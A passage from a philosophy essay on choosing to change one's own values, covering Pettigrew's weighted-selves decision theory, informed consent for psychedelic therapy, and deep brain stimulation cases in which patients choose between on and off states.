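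The remaining approach treats values as beliefs about what is objectively valuable. Anna's utilities are then her best estimates of the one true utility function, and her later self's ratings are evidence about it, much like another expert's opinion. How much weight she should give that evidence depends on how she would form the new opinion. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes he will feel sure he is floating in outer space. This gives him no reason to believe it now, because the mushrooms do not improve his knowledge of where he is. So Anna would have to ask whether the pill would help her notice something true about strangers or only make her feel differently about them.

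Pettigrew rejects this approach because it requires too many objective facts. He accepts that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger, but a single true utility function would also have to specify whether studying physics is better than playing in a band, and by exactly how much. This objection is weaker for moral enhancement than for careers, since many people believe in objective facts about what we owe to strangers. But few of them think those facts determine exactly how many evenings Anna should spend with her family.

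### Averaging present and later selves

Since none of these approaches covers every case, Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group whose members disagree. Anna uses her present beliefs about the facts, because all her selves are trying to get the facts right and her present beliefs can take account of what the others think. Her selves have no such common aim in what they value, so she has to give each of them a say. The utility she should use to make her decision is a weighted average:

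U(outcome) = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Each U is the value one of her selves places on the outcome, each α is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Let w be the weight of Anna's later self and 1 − w the weight of her present self. If she takes the pill, both selves will exist, one before it and one after, and taking it scores:

40(1 − w) + 90w = 40 + 50w

If she refuses, she keeps her present values and the more compassionate self never exists. Pettigrew counts only the selves who exist in a given outcome, so refusing scores 60 whatever the weight w is. Taking the pill is better when w is greater than 0.4.

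Someone might reply that the possible later self should also count against refusing, because she would have thought it a great loss. In that case, refusing scores:

60(1 − w) + 20w = 60 − 40w

If the possible self counts too, taking the pill scores higher than refusing when w is greater than about 0.22. When w is 0.3, for example, taking the pill scores 55 and refusing scores 48. If only selves who would exist count, refusing scores 60, which is higher than the 55 for taking the pill.

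Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, gives a reason to prefer the higher threshold. He discusses someone who will wish he were single if he marries and wish he were married if he stays single, and argues that a prudent person should ignore the attitude they would have had to a life if they had not lived it. The rating of 20 is how Anna would feel about life without the pill if she never led that life, so she should ignore it. Another reason to ignore it is that drugs, cults and accidents could turn Anna into many different people, some of whom would be appalled that she had stayed as she is, and it would be strange if she had to take account of people she will never become.

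### Setting the weight

The answer now depends on w. If Anna is 35 and will live to 80, and every year of her life counts equally, her later self has a weight of 45/80, or about 0.56. Taking the pill then scores about 68, well above not taking it. By this method, most people should change their values early in life if they would be better satisfied afterwards.

Pettigrew doubts that all selves should count equally. He draws on Derek Parfit's idea that we have more reason to care about future selves who are closely connected to us through shared memories, beliefs and values. Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants, but fears he will have lost his socialist ideals by then. He asks his wife to hold him to the plan even if he later begs her not to. Pettigrew takes the case to show that a self with distant values has a weaker claim on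 us. If so, Anna's later self would count for less if the pill were stronger, because she would have less in common with the woman who took it.

In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), Burri objects that this leaves the theory with little practical guidance, since its recommendations depend mostly on the weights and rationality hardly limits them. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando wants to commit part of his pension to charity, although he knows he will later want to keep the money in the family. Pettigrew thinks he should make the commitment because his present self counts for more. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants to spend the money on quirky portraits but will later prefer to give it to charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to the portraits. Burri suggests that her later values might deserve more weight because they are morally better.

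This objection is crucial for a moral enhancement. On Douglas's definition, Anna can expect the pill to improve her motives, so an extra allowance for moral improvement might raise w above 0.4, even though her later self's values are far from her present ones. But Anna would have to agree that the new motives were better, and her present ratings don't show whether she does. She might accept that the compassionate life is morally better and still rate it 40, because she also cares about her family and her work. Or she might think the pill would make her neglect her duties to them.

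Paul's more basic objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is that Pettigrew treats future selves like other people whose votes have to be counted, whereas Anna is asking what to do with her own life. This describes his method fairly, but it does not remove the need to decide how much Anna's later desires matter.

### Comparing one self's utilities with another's

Both thresholds assume that Anna's two selves use the same scale. Utilities are like temperatures, which people can record equally well in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If you multiply all of one self's utilities by a positive number, or add the same amount to all of them, they still represent exactly the same preferences. Each row of the table describes a later self with the same preferences, but the thresholds change:

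| Later self's ratings of refusing and taking | Threshold if only selves who would exist count | Threshold if the possible later self also counts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 90 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 50 and 120 (30 added to each) | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 10 and 45 (each halved) | Taking the pill never wins | 0.36 |

Adding 30 makes no difference if the later self counts whether or not Anna takes the pill, because it raises both options equally. It does matter if the later self counts only when Anna takes the pill. Pettigrew therefore argues that when a choice affects which selves will exist, a person has to match both the zero point and the size of the units.

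People may be unable to empathise accurately with a self who has changed a great deal, so asking Anna to imagine herself in both positions is not enough. Pettigrew instead relies on comparisons between differences. For example, a woman who has taken the pill might judge that she now values her charitable life more than she used to, and that the increase is as large as her old preference for one job over another. Two suitable judgements of this kind, about different outcomes, would fix both the zero and the unit of the scale. This seems possible, but she would have to remember accurately how strongly she used to feel. Anna has not taken the pill, so she could only borrow such judgements from people who had, and would have to assume that she resembled them. Her threshold of 0.4 is therefore far less precise than it looks.

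Which option is best for Anna can also depend on how finely she describes the outcomes. In Pettigrew's example, adopting a child scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. But when he divides the outcome of adopting by whether the child turns out to be introverted or extroverted, and lets the parent's values change when she finds out which, adopting scores 0 and not adopting is better. He answers that the description should include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. This would avoid the inconsistency, but Anna would have to know in advance every detail that might matter to someone with different values.

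### A pill for contentment

Suppose the doctor also has a pill that does nothing for strangers but would make Anna delighted with whatever life she has. She finds the idea repellent and rates taking it at 10, but afterwards she would rate her life at 100. If only selves who would exist count, taking this pill scores 10 + 90w, which is higher than refusing when w is greater than about 0.56. If a stronger version would make her rate her life at 1,000 on the same scale, w only needs to be just over 0.05. If Anna gives her later self any weight at all, taking a strong enough pill will score higher than refusing.

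If the possible later self's rating of refusing the pill also counted, her delight would not favour taking it. She would be delighted with any life, including her old one, so her rating would add the same amount to both options. But the manufacturer could get round this by designing the pill to make her despise her old life as well.

Pettigrew recognises the danger. He shows that, with equal weights, the formula can favour learning to approve of oppression over fighting it, a result he calls monstrous in some cases. He suggests giving no weight to selves whose values are impermissible, and less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present ones. The second measure works only if the weight falls fast enough. For the pill that leads to a rating of 1,000, it would have to fall to about 0.05. This measure would also count against the compassion pill, although most people would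 see an obvious difference between becoming kinder and merely becoming pleased. To capture that difference, Anna has to consider what would satisfy her later self, as well as how satisfied that self would be.

### Reasonable steps and aspiration

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that anyone could calculate an answer to such choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that big decisions are hard or impossible to reverse and change the core of a person, including the beliefs and desires she would need to evaluate them. A person making such a decision is not optimising, and may be doing something closer to picking one of several identical cans of soup, because her reasons are not enough to settle the choice.

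Ullmann-Margalit thought that people could still act reasonably by choosing a smaller change that they could reverse. A couple might live together before marrying, and Anna might ask for a low dose that wears off after a month. This advice seems sensible whatever one thinks of the theory, but it does not entirely solve the problem. At the end of the month, Anna would judge the trial with values that the drug had already altered. If she increased the dose a little each month, she might find each increase acceptable, yet reach a result she would have refused at the start.

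Callard thinks people can have reasons for acquiring a value before they fully grasp it. Someone who aspires to appreciate wine cannot yet taste what a connoisseur tastes, but she has some idea that there is something worth appreciating. Callard calls her reasons proleptic, meaning that they are provisional and directed at a value she does not yet fully understand. She can act rationally on them while her understanding improves. Callard thinks parenthood is often less of a leap into the unknown than Paul suggests, since many people have been thinking and learning about it for years before they try to have a child.

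Callard's account fits some possible Annas very well. If she already volunteers at a hospice, admires the nurses and suspects that they understand something she does not, she has a reason to want more compassion that does not depend on how pleased she would be to have it. But an aspirant usually comes to see why a new value matters by practicing it, and she can give up if it disappoints her. A pill that worked overnight would skip this process. On Callard's account, Anna therefore has a good reason to want more compassion, but a weaker reason to get it from a pill.

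### The case for protecting present ends

One can argue against all of these proposals that a rational agent protects the ends she already has. Suppose Anna wants her elderly parents to have company. She is one of the few people who will provide it, so if she cares less about it, they will probably be lonelier. Her present aim therefore gives her a reason to avoid a pill that would make her spend her evenings elsewhere. She might be perfectly happy after taking it, but her happiness would not give her parents the company she now wants them to have.

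The argument does not apply to every preference. Pettigrew's brother hated broccoli and refused to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it. This was a poor reason, since he cared about enjoying his food and would have enjoyed the broccoli. A person who wants only pleasant experiences can welcome a change in what pleases her. But Anna's wish is about her parents, so she has reason to protect it, and she has a similar reason to protect any other aim that concerns something beyond her own satisfaction.

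A person's present aims can also favour changing her values. If a donor promised to build a hospital in return for Anna taking the pill, she might rate taking it above 60 by her present values. The argument therefore creates a presumption against changing one's values, which other present aims can outweigh.

Whether present ends should have sole authority is harder to settle. One argument for giving them that authority is that Anna has no other values to decide with, and even a decision to respect her later self has to come from the person she is now. Pettigrew replies that this would make the present self a dictator, and that Anna could never escape her current values unless doing so served them. At fifteen, she could have used the same argument against becoming the woman she is today. The argument for present ends seems strong enough to show that Anna can rationally refuse the pill. Showing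 that it would be irrational to take it would also require showing that her later desires give her no reasons of their own, which expected utility theory does not establish.

The argument's force depends on how deep the change goes. It gives the man who is ashamed of shouting at his children no reason to refuse a drug for his temper, since the drug would help him do what he already wants. It applies most directly when the change would alter how much weight a person gives to values she already has, as in Anna's case, because she can see exactly which of her present aims would suffer. But if Anna already wishes she cared more about strangers, her present aims conflict, and she can't decide which to follow just by trying to protect them.

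The argument is strongest when a change would give someone entirely new ends that none of her present values support. A committed vegetarian can know that she would stop caring about animals if she became a vampire, even without knowing what being a vampire is like. Her ignorance may prevent her from valuing the new life as a whole, but she can still see what she would lose by her present standards. The argument has much less force against redirecting a paedophile's desires towards adults, because he may already have the end of never harming a child and want the change to protect it.

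## Whether informed consent can cover an unknown change of values

A bad decision can still give someone else permission to act. In one of Jacobs's examples, a drunk first-time gambler bets his life savings on one spin of a roulette wheel. If he loses, the casino may keep the money, however foolish the bet was. In another, someone pays $20 to roll a die with an unknown number of sides and gets an unspecified surprise if it lands on a one. Nobody could work out the expected value of this bet, but people are free to make it. So even if Anna can't use expected utility theory to decide whether to take the compassion pill, her agreement may still permit the doctor to give it to her.

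Valid consent requires more understanding in medicine than in gambling. A gambler who thinks black must come up after four reds has still made a valid bet. But if a volunteer in a clinical trial believes that its purpose is to treat her, when it is really to collect data, bioethicists question whether her consent is valid. The standard is higher in medicine because the doctor knows far more than the patient and has a duty to look after her. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that a person needs to know more to consent to a treatment than to be autonomous in agreeing to it, so ignorance can invalidate her consent without undermining her autonomy. A patient who cannot know how a treatment will change her values might therefore agree to it autonomously without giving valid consent.

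### The argument that transformation defeats consent

*Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, 2023) describes a 55-year-old with cancer of the tongue and the floor of the mouth. Surgeons explain in depth how an operation will affect eating, drinking and speaking. They then remove the cancer and rebuild the mouth with skin and fat from the forearm. Six months later, the patient agrees the explanation was accurate, but feels low, disappointed and resentful in a way that is hard to put into words.

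The argument that such treatments defeat informed consent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A patient gives informed consent only if she understands the facts that matter to her decision.
2. To understand those facts, she must grasp the possible outcomes well enough to weigh them by her values.
3. If a treatment may transform her, she cannot know beforehand what the outcome will be like or which values she will then have.
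4. So she cannot give informed consent to it.

Few people dispute the first premise, and the third comes from L. A. Paul's account of transformative experience. The second has some support in guidance from Britain's General Medical Council, which asks whether a patient can use the relevant information to make a decision. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon doubt that anyone can use information about a life they will judge by values they do not yet have.

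Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon think this leaves doctors with a dilemma. A surgeon who treats the operation as ordinary has to decide how much information is enough, but no amount would be. If he accepts that it may transform the patient, he has no basis for choosing what to tell her. They reject a comparison with trials of experimental drugs, in which doctors can name the risks but not say how likely they are. Better data would largely solve that problem, but a patient would still not know what it might mean to become a different sort of person.

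If this argument is sound, it applies to much of medicine. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon cite a paper by Havi Carel, Ian James Kidd and Richard Pettigrew, who hold that serious illness can itself transform people, so the patient with mouth cancer might have changed without surgery too. Jacobs makes the same point about withholding treatment. A doctor who refused to operate because the patient couldn't give informed consent would spare them an uninformed choice but leave them to die painfully. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon conclude instead that doctors should stop treating respect for autonomy as decisive when choosing how to help such patients.

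The bioethicist Joona Räsänen argues that abortion is a transformative experience, and that consent to it may therefore be less stable than people assume. In *Can unpredictability undermine consent?*, Sakr (2025) answers him with a similar objection, arguing that continuing a pregnancy is often even less predictable. A pregnant woman has to do one or the other, so an argument that disqualifies both choices cannot guide her or her doctor. Sakr concludes that consent does not require this kind of foresight. The law requires doctors to disclose material clinical risks and reasonable alternatives, but it does not require anyone to predict what a patient will later value. This is a good reason to doubt the second premise, although meeting the legal minimum does not always fulfil a doctor's moral duties. A doctor who knows that a treatment often changes people's values should surely tell the patient.

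Jacobs's own discussion suggests another reason for doubt. He accepts that a woman who believes abortion is wrong can still give valid consent to one. In his view, she must know how each option bears on her values, but she need not choose in line with them. This requirement is weaker than it first seems, and a patient might meet it without being able to imagine her later life.

### How far psychedelics change people's values

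Most of the recent debate concerns psychedelic-assisted therapy, in which a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin (the active ingredient in magic mushrooms) with a therapist's support. Many people feel the boundary between themselves and the world dissolve, and come away convinced that they have learned something profound. In *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, Villiger reports that an average of 76% of participants across several studies ranked the experience among the most meaningful of their lives when asked 6 to 14 months later. The therapy is a good test case because patients usually take it to treat depression or addiction, but it may also change what they care about. *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted treatments in psychiatry*, a review of the field, notes that unpredictable long-term changes in belief make it harder for doctors to tell patients what to expect.

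Estimates of how often values change depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *A Transformative Trip?* (2024), Neitzke-Spruill, Beit and colleagues analysed interviews with 26 people who had attended psychedelic retreats. All but one reported some change in their identity, values, desires or behaviour, and 20 described insights that seemed impossible to reach without the drug. But changes in behaviour were the most common, and people often go on retreats hoping to change.

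Jacobs cites an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies that gives much lower figures. 18% of participants said that their values had changed for the better and 5% for the worse, so at least three-quarters reported no change in their values. For relationships with other people, the figures were 25% and 7%. Other studies have found that people score higher on openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and attention to one's feelings, for weeks or months after a session. However, Jacobs notes that some research centres found much smaller changes in attitudes than others.

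Recovery may explain some of these changes, since a person who is no longer depressed will want different things, but Jacobs doubts that it explains all of them. One patient treated for depression became a vegetarian and remained one. In a trial of psilocybin for smokers, the participants smoked an average of 18 cigarettes a day and had tried to quit seven times, yet many of those who succeeded later called quitting one of the least important effects of the treatment.

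Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, and participants can usually tell whether they have taken a psychedelic, so their expectations may account for some of it. Reports from other people would help, but they conflict. According to *Defining Transformative Experiences*, follow-ups 2 and 14 months after psilocybin found lasting positive changes in attitudes and behaviour, and people who knew the participants agreed. But Caporuscio (2026), in *The trip is not the transformation*, mentions a study of retreats using ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew, in which friends and family did not see the inner transformation that participants described. A doctor could honestly tell a patient that a change of values is possible, that most people who notice one welcome it, and that a few do not, but could not tell her what her own change would be.

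### Telling patients what nobody knows

The bioethicists William Smith and Dominic Sisti propose "enhanced consent." Doctors would tell patients that they may lose their sense of self, become more outgoing, or become more spiritual even if they are not spiritual now, and would ask whether any of these changes would be difficult for them. Smith and another colleague, Paul Appelbaum, suggest that patients also talk to people who have had the treatment. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon object that this only adds information, and information cannot convey what a transformation will be like.

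A doctor cannot have a duty to disclose something that nobody can know. He can say that the drug may change the patient's values, describe the changes that other people have reported, and admit that he cannot tell her how hers would feel. If she understands this, she knows that she is taking a gamble and roughly what is at stake. Jacobs replies that a patient either understands the important facts or does not, and that medicine would never excuse such a gap for any other treatment. His reply seems too strict. A fact that a surgeon forgot to mention is clearly different from one that a patient could learn only by having the treatment. Jacobs himself says that patients cannot fully imagine what any mind-altering medicine is like before they first take it. If that were enough to invalidate consent, patients could not validly consent to a first sedative either.

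Smith and Sisti also point out that people consent to marriages, jobs and ordinary psychotherapy without fully imagining what they will be like. The bioethicists Brent Kious, Andrew Peterson and Amy McGuire have questioned whether psychedelics are a special case. Villiger thinks consent to psychedelic therapy is possible but rejects these comparisons. Couples get to know each other gradually and can separate, and most people can leave a job they dislike. A single psychedelic session can have effects that are hard to reverse, and patients cannot easily stop it halfway through. These differences give doctors good reason to be more careful, but they don't show that a patient who understands them cannot consent.

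Admitting ignorance therefore seems to answer the first half of the third premise, but it doesn't answer the second half, about the patient's values. If the doctor knew exactly what the pill would do and told Anna everything, she could authorise him to give it to her, but her present and later ratings would still conflict.

Jacobs disagrees with his critics less than he seems to, because he accepts that patients can authorise a transformative treatment. He does not want doctors to stop offering psychedelic therapy in trials, but he would rather not call patients' agreement "informed consent" when they cannot base the choice on their values. He also advises doctors to warn some patients that the illness they came with may later seem minor compared with everything else that happened, which is good advice whatever the agreement is called.

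### Patients who want to leave their present life

Villiger argues that some patients can do more than authorise a gamble. He contrasts them with Paul's example of a blind saxophonist who could have surgery that might let him see. The saxophonist likes the life he has built around touch and sound, so a transformation threatens much of what he values, whereas someone with severe depression usually wants her outlook to change. Villiger borrows the structure of his argument from the philosopher Rachel McKinnon's discussion of gender transition. Many trans people know from experience that they will almost certainly be unhappy if they do not transition, so they can rationally choose to transition even if they cannot imagine the result.

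An invented case shows how this works. Ben, a lifelong atheist, has been severely depressed for ten years. From 0 to 100, he rates staying depressed at 10 and recovering at 80. He rates recovering and becoming deeply spiritual at only 40, because he would find it embarrassing. Suppose the therapy has a 55% chance of leaving him as he is, a 35% chance of curing him, and a 10% chance of curing him and making him spiritual. By his present values, having the therapy scores:

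0.55 × 10 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.10 × 40 = 37.5

This is far above the 10 he gives to staying depressed. If he rated the spiritual outcome at 0, the therapy would still score 33.5. Ben needs to know only that he might become spiritual, roughly how likely that is, and how much he would mind, not what a spiritual life feels like. A spiritual later self would presumably also prefer that life to ten more years of depression. Since both selves prefer the therapy, Ben does not need to decide whose values count.

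This is why Villiger's argument goes further than a reply about disclosure. For patients like Ben, it uses evidence about other people to address their ignorance, and the change in standards does no harm because the old and new standards agree. The argument would not help Anna, who is content with her life and whose two selves disagree about the pill.

The argument depends on good evidence about benefits and risks. Villiger cites pooled figures in which 57% of patients improved substantially and 45% recovered almost completely. He also reports lingering negative symptoms in 0.9% of 250 participants at Johns Hopkins University and 0.9% of 110 at a Swiss laboratory. He acknowledges that these results come from small, closely supervised trials that excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders, so they may not hold in ordinary clinics. Jacobs adds that three participants in one trial for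 treatment-resistant depression showed suicidal behaviour.

These figures also don't measure what Ben needs to know. Symptom scores measure whether patients became less depressed, not whether they stopped caring about their old friends. While 0.9% had negative symptoms, 5% of people in the pooled analysis said their values had changed for the worse. Villiger's account would be more convincing if trials routinely recorded changes in values, preferably with reports from people who know the patients well.

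Patients also often have alternatives to staying ill. Jacobs cites a trial that compared psilocybin with a standard antidepressant and found no significant difference in their effects on depression. If an ordinary drug would help Ben just as much, he has less reason to risk an unwanted change in his beliefs. However, the citalopram experiments suggest that antidepressants may affect moral attitudes too. Villiger's reasoning works best for patients who have already tried other treatments without success.

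He is less sure about smokers, because smoking may not make their lives bad enough to justify the gamble. Many participants in the trial later called quitting unimportant, which he takes as evidence that they had not suffered much from smoking and had not understood what the treatment would mean for them. This inference seems mistaken. People who have tried to quit seven times probably care a great deal about quitting. They may have thought it less important afterwards because their values had changed, in which case their later view tells us little about what they wanted before. Similarly, a woman who marries a classmate from her Spanish class may later call the Spanish the least important thing she got from it, even though she knew what she was signing up for when she enrolled.

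### Who does the changing

*Transient or transformative?* (Caporuscio, 2026) questions how much the drug session changes people. The drug may give a patient a vivid new view of her life, but the change usually lasts only if she then acts on it while sober, for example by seeing different people or giving up old habits. Caporuscio thinks this process is more like Paul's example of falling in love, which takes many small decisions, than Paul's example of a vampire, who wakes up with new values after one bite. On this view, the person who signs the consent form and the person who makes the later choices have enough in common for the earlier consent to remain meaningful.

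If change usually happens this way, both problems are less serious. The patient learns more about her new outlook before she commits to it, and has time to compare it with her old one. The ayahuasca study is consistent with this, since people can feel transformed and still behave much as before. But Caporuscio also describes a man who had been drinking since he was seventeen and found alcohol "irrelevant" after one session. He may have needed many sober decisions to stay away from it, but the session seems to have changed how much he wanted to drink before he made any of them.

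The later decisions may also be less independent than they seem. Villiger notes that psychedelics can make people more suggestible for some time after the session. Even after that wears off, the patient, like Anna after a month on a trial dose, is judging the change by values it has already altered. Jacobs quotes a comparison between psychoanalysis and religious conversion, in which a person may imagine that she could always go back, but once converted no longer wants to. The change of standards is therefore less abrupt on Caporuscio's account, but it still happens. The account is most reassuring for a patient who can still see the merits of her old values.

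### How much the permission covers

Someone who agrees to an unknown change has not agreed to everything that might follow. Jacobs points out that a patient who consents to an operation under anaesthetic does not allow the surgeon to take out an infected appendix he happens to find. Similarly, Ben's consent covers giving him the drug and running the risks the doctor described. It can also cover the risk of changes that nobody foresaw, if the doctor told him there might be some. But accepting a risk that the drug will change his values is different from allowing another person to choose the new ones. Ben's consent to a drug that might make him spiritual does not allow his therapist to convert him, for example. This matters most while the drug is working and shortly afterwards, when Ben will be unusually open to suggestion.

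## Deep brain stimulation and the choice between two states of oneself

Unlike someone who has taken psilocybin, a patient with deep brain stimulation (DBS) can sometimes return briefly to her old outlook and judge the new one from there, because many of the treatment's effects stop when the current stops.

In DBS, surgeons place electrodes in a chosen region of the brain and connect them by wires under the skin to a pulse generator, usually in the chest. Clinicians program the generator wirelessly, setting the strength, length and frequency of the pulses (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018, *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*). Patients can use a simpler device to change the settings within limits the clinician has fixed. Nobody knows exactly why the pulses help. An older theory is that they silence the neurons around the electrode, much as destroying the tissue would,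 but only while the current flows. A newer theory is that the pulses break up abnormal rhythms across a whole brain circuit (Sremic, Krsek and Baticic, 2025, *Deep Brain Stimulation*).

American regulators approved DBS for Parkinson's disease in 2002. The usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. Part of it is connected to the limbic system, which is involved in emotion, so current meant to improve movement can also alter mood. Some patients become manic. Doctors can usually deal with this by adjusting the settings, but *Programming for Stimulation-Induced Transient Nonmotor Psychiatric Symptoms* warns that turning down the current may make movement worse.

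The psychological effects of DBS mostly fade within a few hours of doctors switching the stimulator off, whereas some psychiatric drugs take weeks to leave the body. A doctor can therefore ask the same person the same question with the stimulator on and off, perhaps on the same day. This makes DBS the nearest thing to a test of the consent problem. Anna could not make this comparison after taking a permanent pill.

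### The man who chose the psychiatric ward

The Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described the best-known case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). Three years after starting DBS for advanced Parkinson's disease, a 62-year-old man entered hospital with mania caused by the stimulation. He was behaving chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and had run up serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help, and he was no longer competent to make his own decisions.

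When the doctors adjusted the stimulator, his mood returned to normal and he regained his insight and judgement, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. The doctors could find no setting that let him both move and think clearly. In *Ethical issues relating to deep brain stimulation for psychiatric disorders*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) recall that the range of workable settings had narrowed as the disease progressed.

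This left him to choose between living in a nursing home, mentally well but severely disabled, and living on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks reasonably well. After a thorough ethical evaluation, the doctors relied on the choice he made without stimulation, when they considered him competent. He chose the stimulation and the ward. He was legally committed in accordance with his own wishes, although committal usually overrides a patient's refusal to enter hospital.

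### What he may have been choosing

In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, the philosopher Walter Glannon thinks the man chose the lesser of two evils. Assuming he could compare the two states, he found the loss of movement worse than the mania. Glannon contrasts him with Sigmund Freud, who had a painful cancer of the mouth for many years but took nothing stronger than aspirin until the very end, because he wanted to think clearly. Glannon considers neither preference irrational.

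Glannon sees a paradox in the Dutch case. The man made an autonomous decision that immediately ended his autonomy, because once the stimulator was on he could no longer competently decide whether to continue. Glannon also asks who benefits from the treatment if mania turns the patient into a different person. He answers that a manic man could probably still remember being unable to move, which may be enough continuity for him to benefit from the relief.

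The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer emphasises authenticity instead. In *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (2011), she argues that some patients feel alienated from themselves under DBS, while others feel authentic only when the stimulator is on. In *Authenticity or autonomy?* (2013), she suggests that the Dutch patient may have belonged to the second group. She equates autonomy with mental competence, so on her account he was autonomous only without stimulation. But he may have chosen stimulation because he felt more like himself with it. If so, his doctors could get a competent answer only by asking him in a state he found alien.

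Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that Kraemer's explanation is speculation, because it rests on her interpretation and not on the patient's testimony. The objection is fair, although Kraemer offers the explanation only as a possibility. It also applies to Glannon, who has to assume that the man was comparing two kinds of suffering. The man might instead have enjoyed being manic, or dreaded nursing homes. His choice alone can't show which explanation is right. Kraemer's more general point, that a patient can be competent in one state and feel authentic in another, doesn't depend on what this man felt.

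### Why the off state should decide

The doctors relied on his answer without stimulation because only then could he understand and weigh the options. In other cases, the same reasoning can favour the on state. In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D'Sa (2025) imagine a woman whose epilepsy responds well to DBS. When the stimulator is off, her seizures make it hard for her to retain and weigh information, so her doctors should ask her for decisions when it is on. They recommend that whenever a patient with DBS seems to lack capacity, doctors should try the opposite state before concluding that the patient cannot decide.

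The off state isn't neutral either. The Dutch patient was bedridden in it, which may have led him to give more weight to movement than he otherwise would. Glannon replies that neither desperation nor mild depression is enough to make someone incompetent, and that this patient showed no obvious emotional impairment. This is a good reason to accept his consent as valid, but it doesn't show that he was judging the two lives impartially.

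Competence helps even less when a patient is competent in both states, as Anna would be before and after her pill. Meier and D'Sa imagine Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and then develops bowel cancer. She can have a simple operation that would make her life more comfortable but leave the cancer in place, or a harder one that might remove it. Her brain stimulator helps her move but lowers her mood. When it is on, she thinks the harder operation is too risky and the recovery intolerable, but when it is off, she feels able to face both. She fully understands her options in both states. Researchers have found changes in attitudes to risk among real Parkinson's patients treated with deep brain stimulation.

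Meier and D'Sa discuss five ways to proceed:

| Approach | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the answer Ruth gives in her usual state | She spends most of her time with this outlook | Her settings may have to change after the operation |
| Follow her latest answer | She has had the most time to reflect | She may have spent very little time in that state |
| Follow her earliest answer | She will usually have given it in her usual state | She has had the least time to reflect, and the law lets competent patients change their minds |
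| Record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other | She may come to agree with herself | She still has to judge the reasons from one state or the other |
| Change the treatments on offer until she makes the same choice in both states | The disagreement disappears | There may be no suitable treatment, and she may lose a real choice |

They do not recommend one approach for every patient. Ruth's stimulator is always either on or off, so she cannot compare her answers from a neutral point of view. Patients often cannot tell which parts of their reasoning come from the stimulation. Doctors also cannot assume the unstimulated answer is the authentic one, because someone who has lived with a stimulator for years may see it as part of herself.

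Showing Ruth her earlier reasons seems the most promising approach, though it would take a lot of the doctors' time. When her mood is better, she could read that she refused the operation because she could not bear the recovery, and ask whether the recovery would really be so bad or only seemed so because she was low. This could correct a mistake about the facts, but it would be less useful to Anna, whose two selves agree about the facts.

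In the Dutch case, only the answer the man gave without stimulation could count as consent, because he was competent only then. But that does not explain why his answer should hold for the rest of his life. Glannon compares the choice to an advance directive, in which a competent person leaves instructions for a time when she can no longer decide. But people with dementia lose competence gradually and permanently, while this man lost it at once and could regain it. Glannon therefore thinks the doctors had a duty to offer to stop the stimulation later so that he could reconsider. If he competently refused such reviews in advance, they would have to respect his refusal, which would make his decision something like a Ulysses contract (an advance instruction that binds a person's later self).

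### Trying a state before committing to it

Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, argues that DBS can partly overcome the problem of transformative experience. He calls a change reversible in the "full-blooded" sense if the person has some control over when each state occurs. A cold is temporary but doesn't meet this standard, because nobody can decide when it will end. Many effects of DBS do meet it, unlike the effects of brain surgery that destroys tissue.

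A DBS patient, unlike L. A. Paul's would-be vampire, can enter the new state, learn what it is like, leave it and then decide whether to return. Pugh's example is the Dutch patient, who had experienced both mania with good movement and a clear mind with severe disability. A patient choosing irreversible surgery would have to commit before knowing what the new state was like.

Control also lets patients act on what they learn. Suppose a woman accepts a 5% risk that DBS will make her irritable, and then becomes irritable. She may have been willing to take the risk but not to live with the result. With DBS, she can turn the stimulator down or off, whereas she could not reverse destructive surgery.

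DBS is not completely reversible. Inserting electrodes damages a small amount of brain tissue and can leave scars. Pugh mentions two patients who developed epilepsy after DBS for chronic pain. He also cites Diana Ruge and colleagues, who found that in people treated for movement disorders for more than four and a half years, some benefits lasted after the current stopped. An earlier study found no lasting benefit after six months, so long-term stimulation may reorganise the brain.

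Pugh replies that this reorganisation takes years, which gives patients plenty of time to stop, and that the lasting effect in these patients was good. His reply is convincing when the lasting effect is easier movement, but less so when it is a change in values. A patient whose outlook shifts a little each year may see no reason to stop, and by the time she wants to compare her new outlook with her old one, switching off the stimulation may no longer bring the old one back. Meier and D'Sa say doctors should warn patients if long stimulation threatens their ability to return to their earlier state.

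Nobody can try DBS before the operation, so the patient has to consent to the electrodes without knowing how the stimulation will affect her. Pugh's argument therefore applies mainly to her later decisions about whether to continue it.

A more serious difficulty is that the new state may impair the person's judgement of it. Mania may make a man think his life is going wonderfully. If he waits until the mania has passed to judge it, he has to rely on memory, which his misery may distort. The Dutch patient's debts were at least evidence that did not depend on his mood. Similar evidence, such as bank statements or a wife's account of the past month, could help other patients check their impressions.

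Even a perfect trial would only teach Anna what each state is like, which might not settle which one to choose. If a stimulator made her more compassionate every other week, she might prefer whichever state she was in at the time.

### How often DBS changes personality

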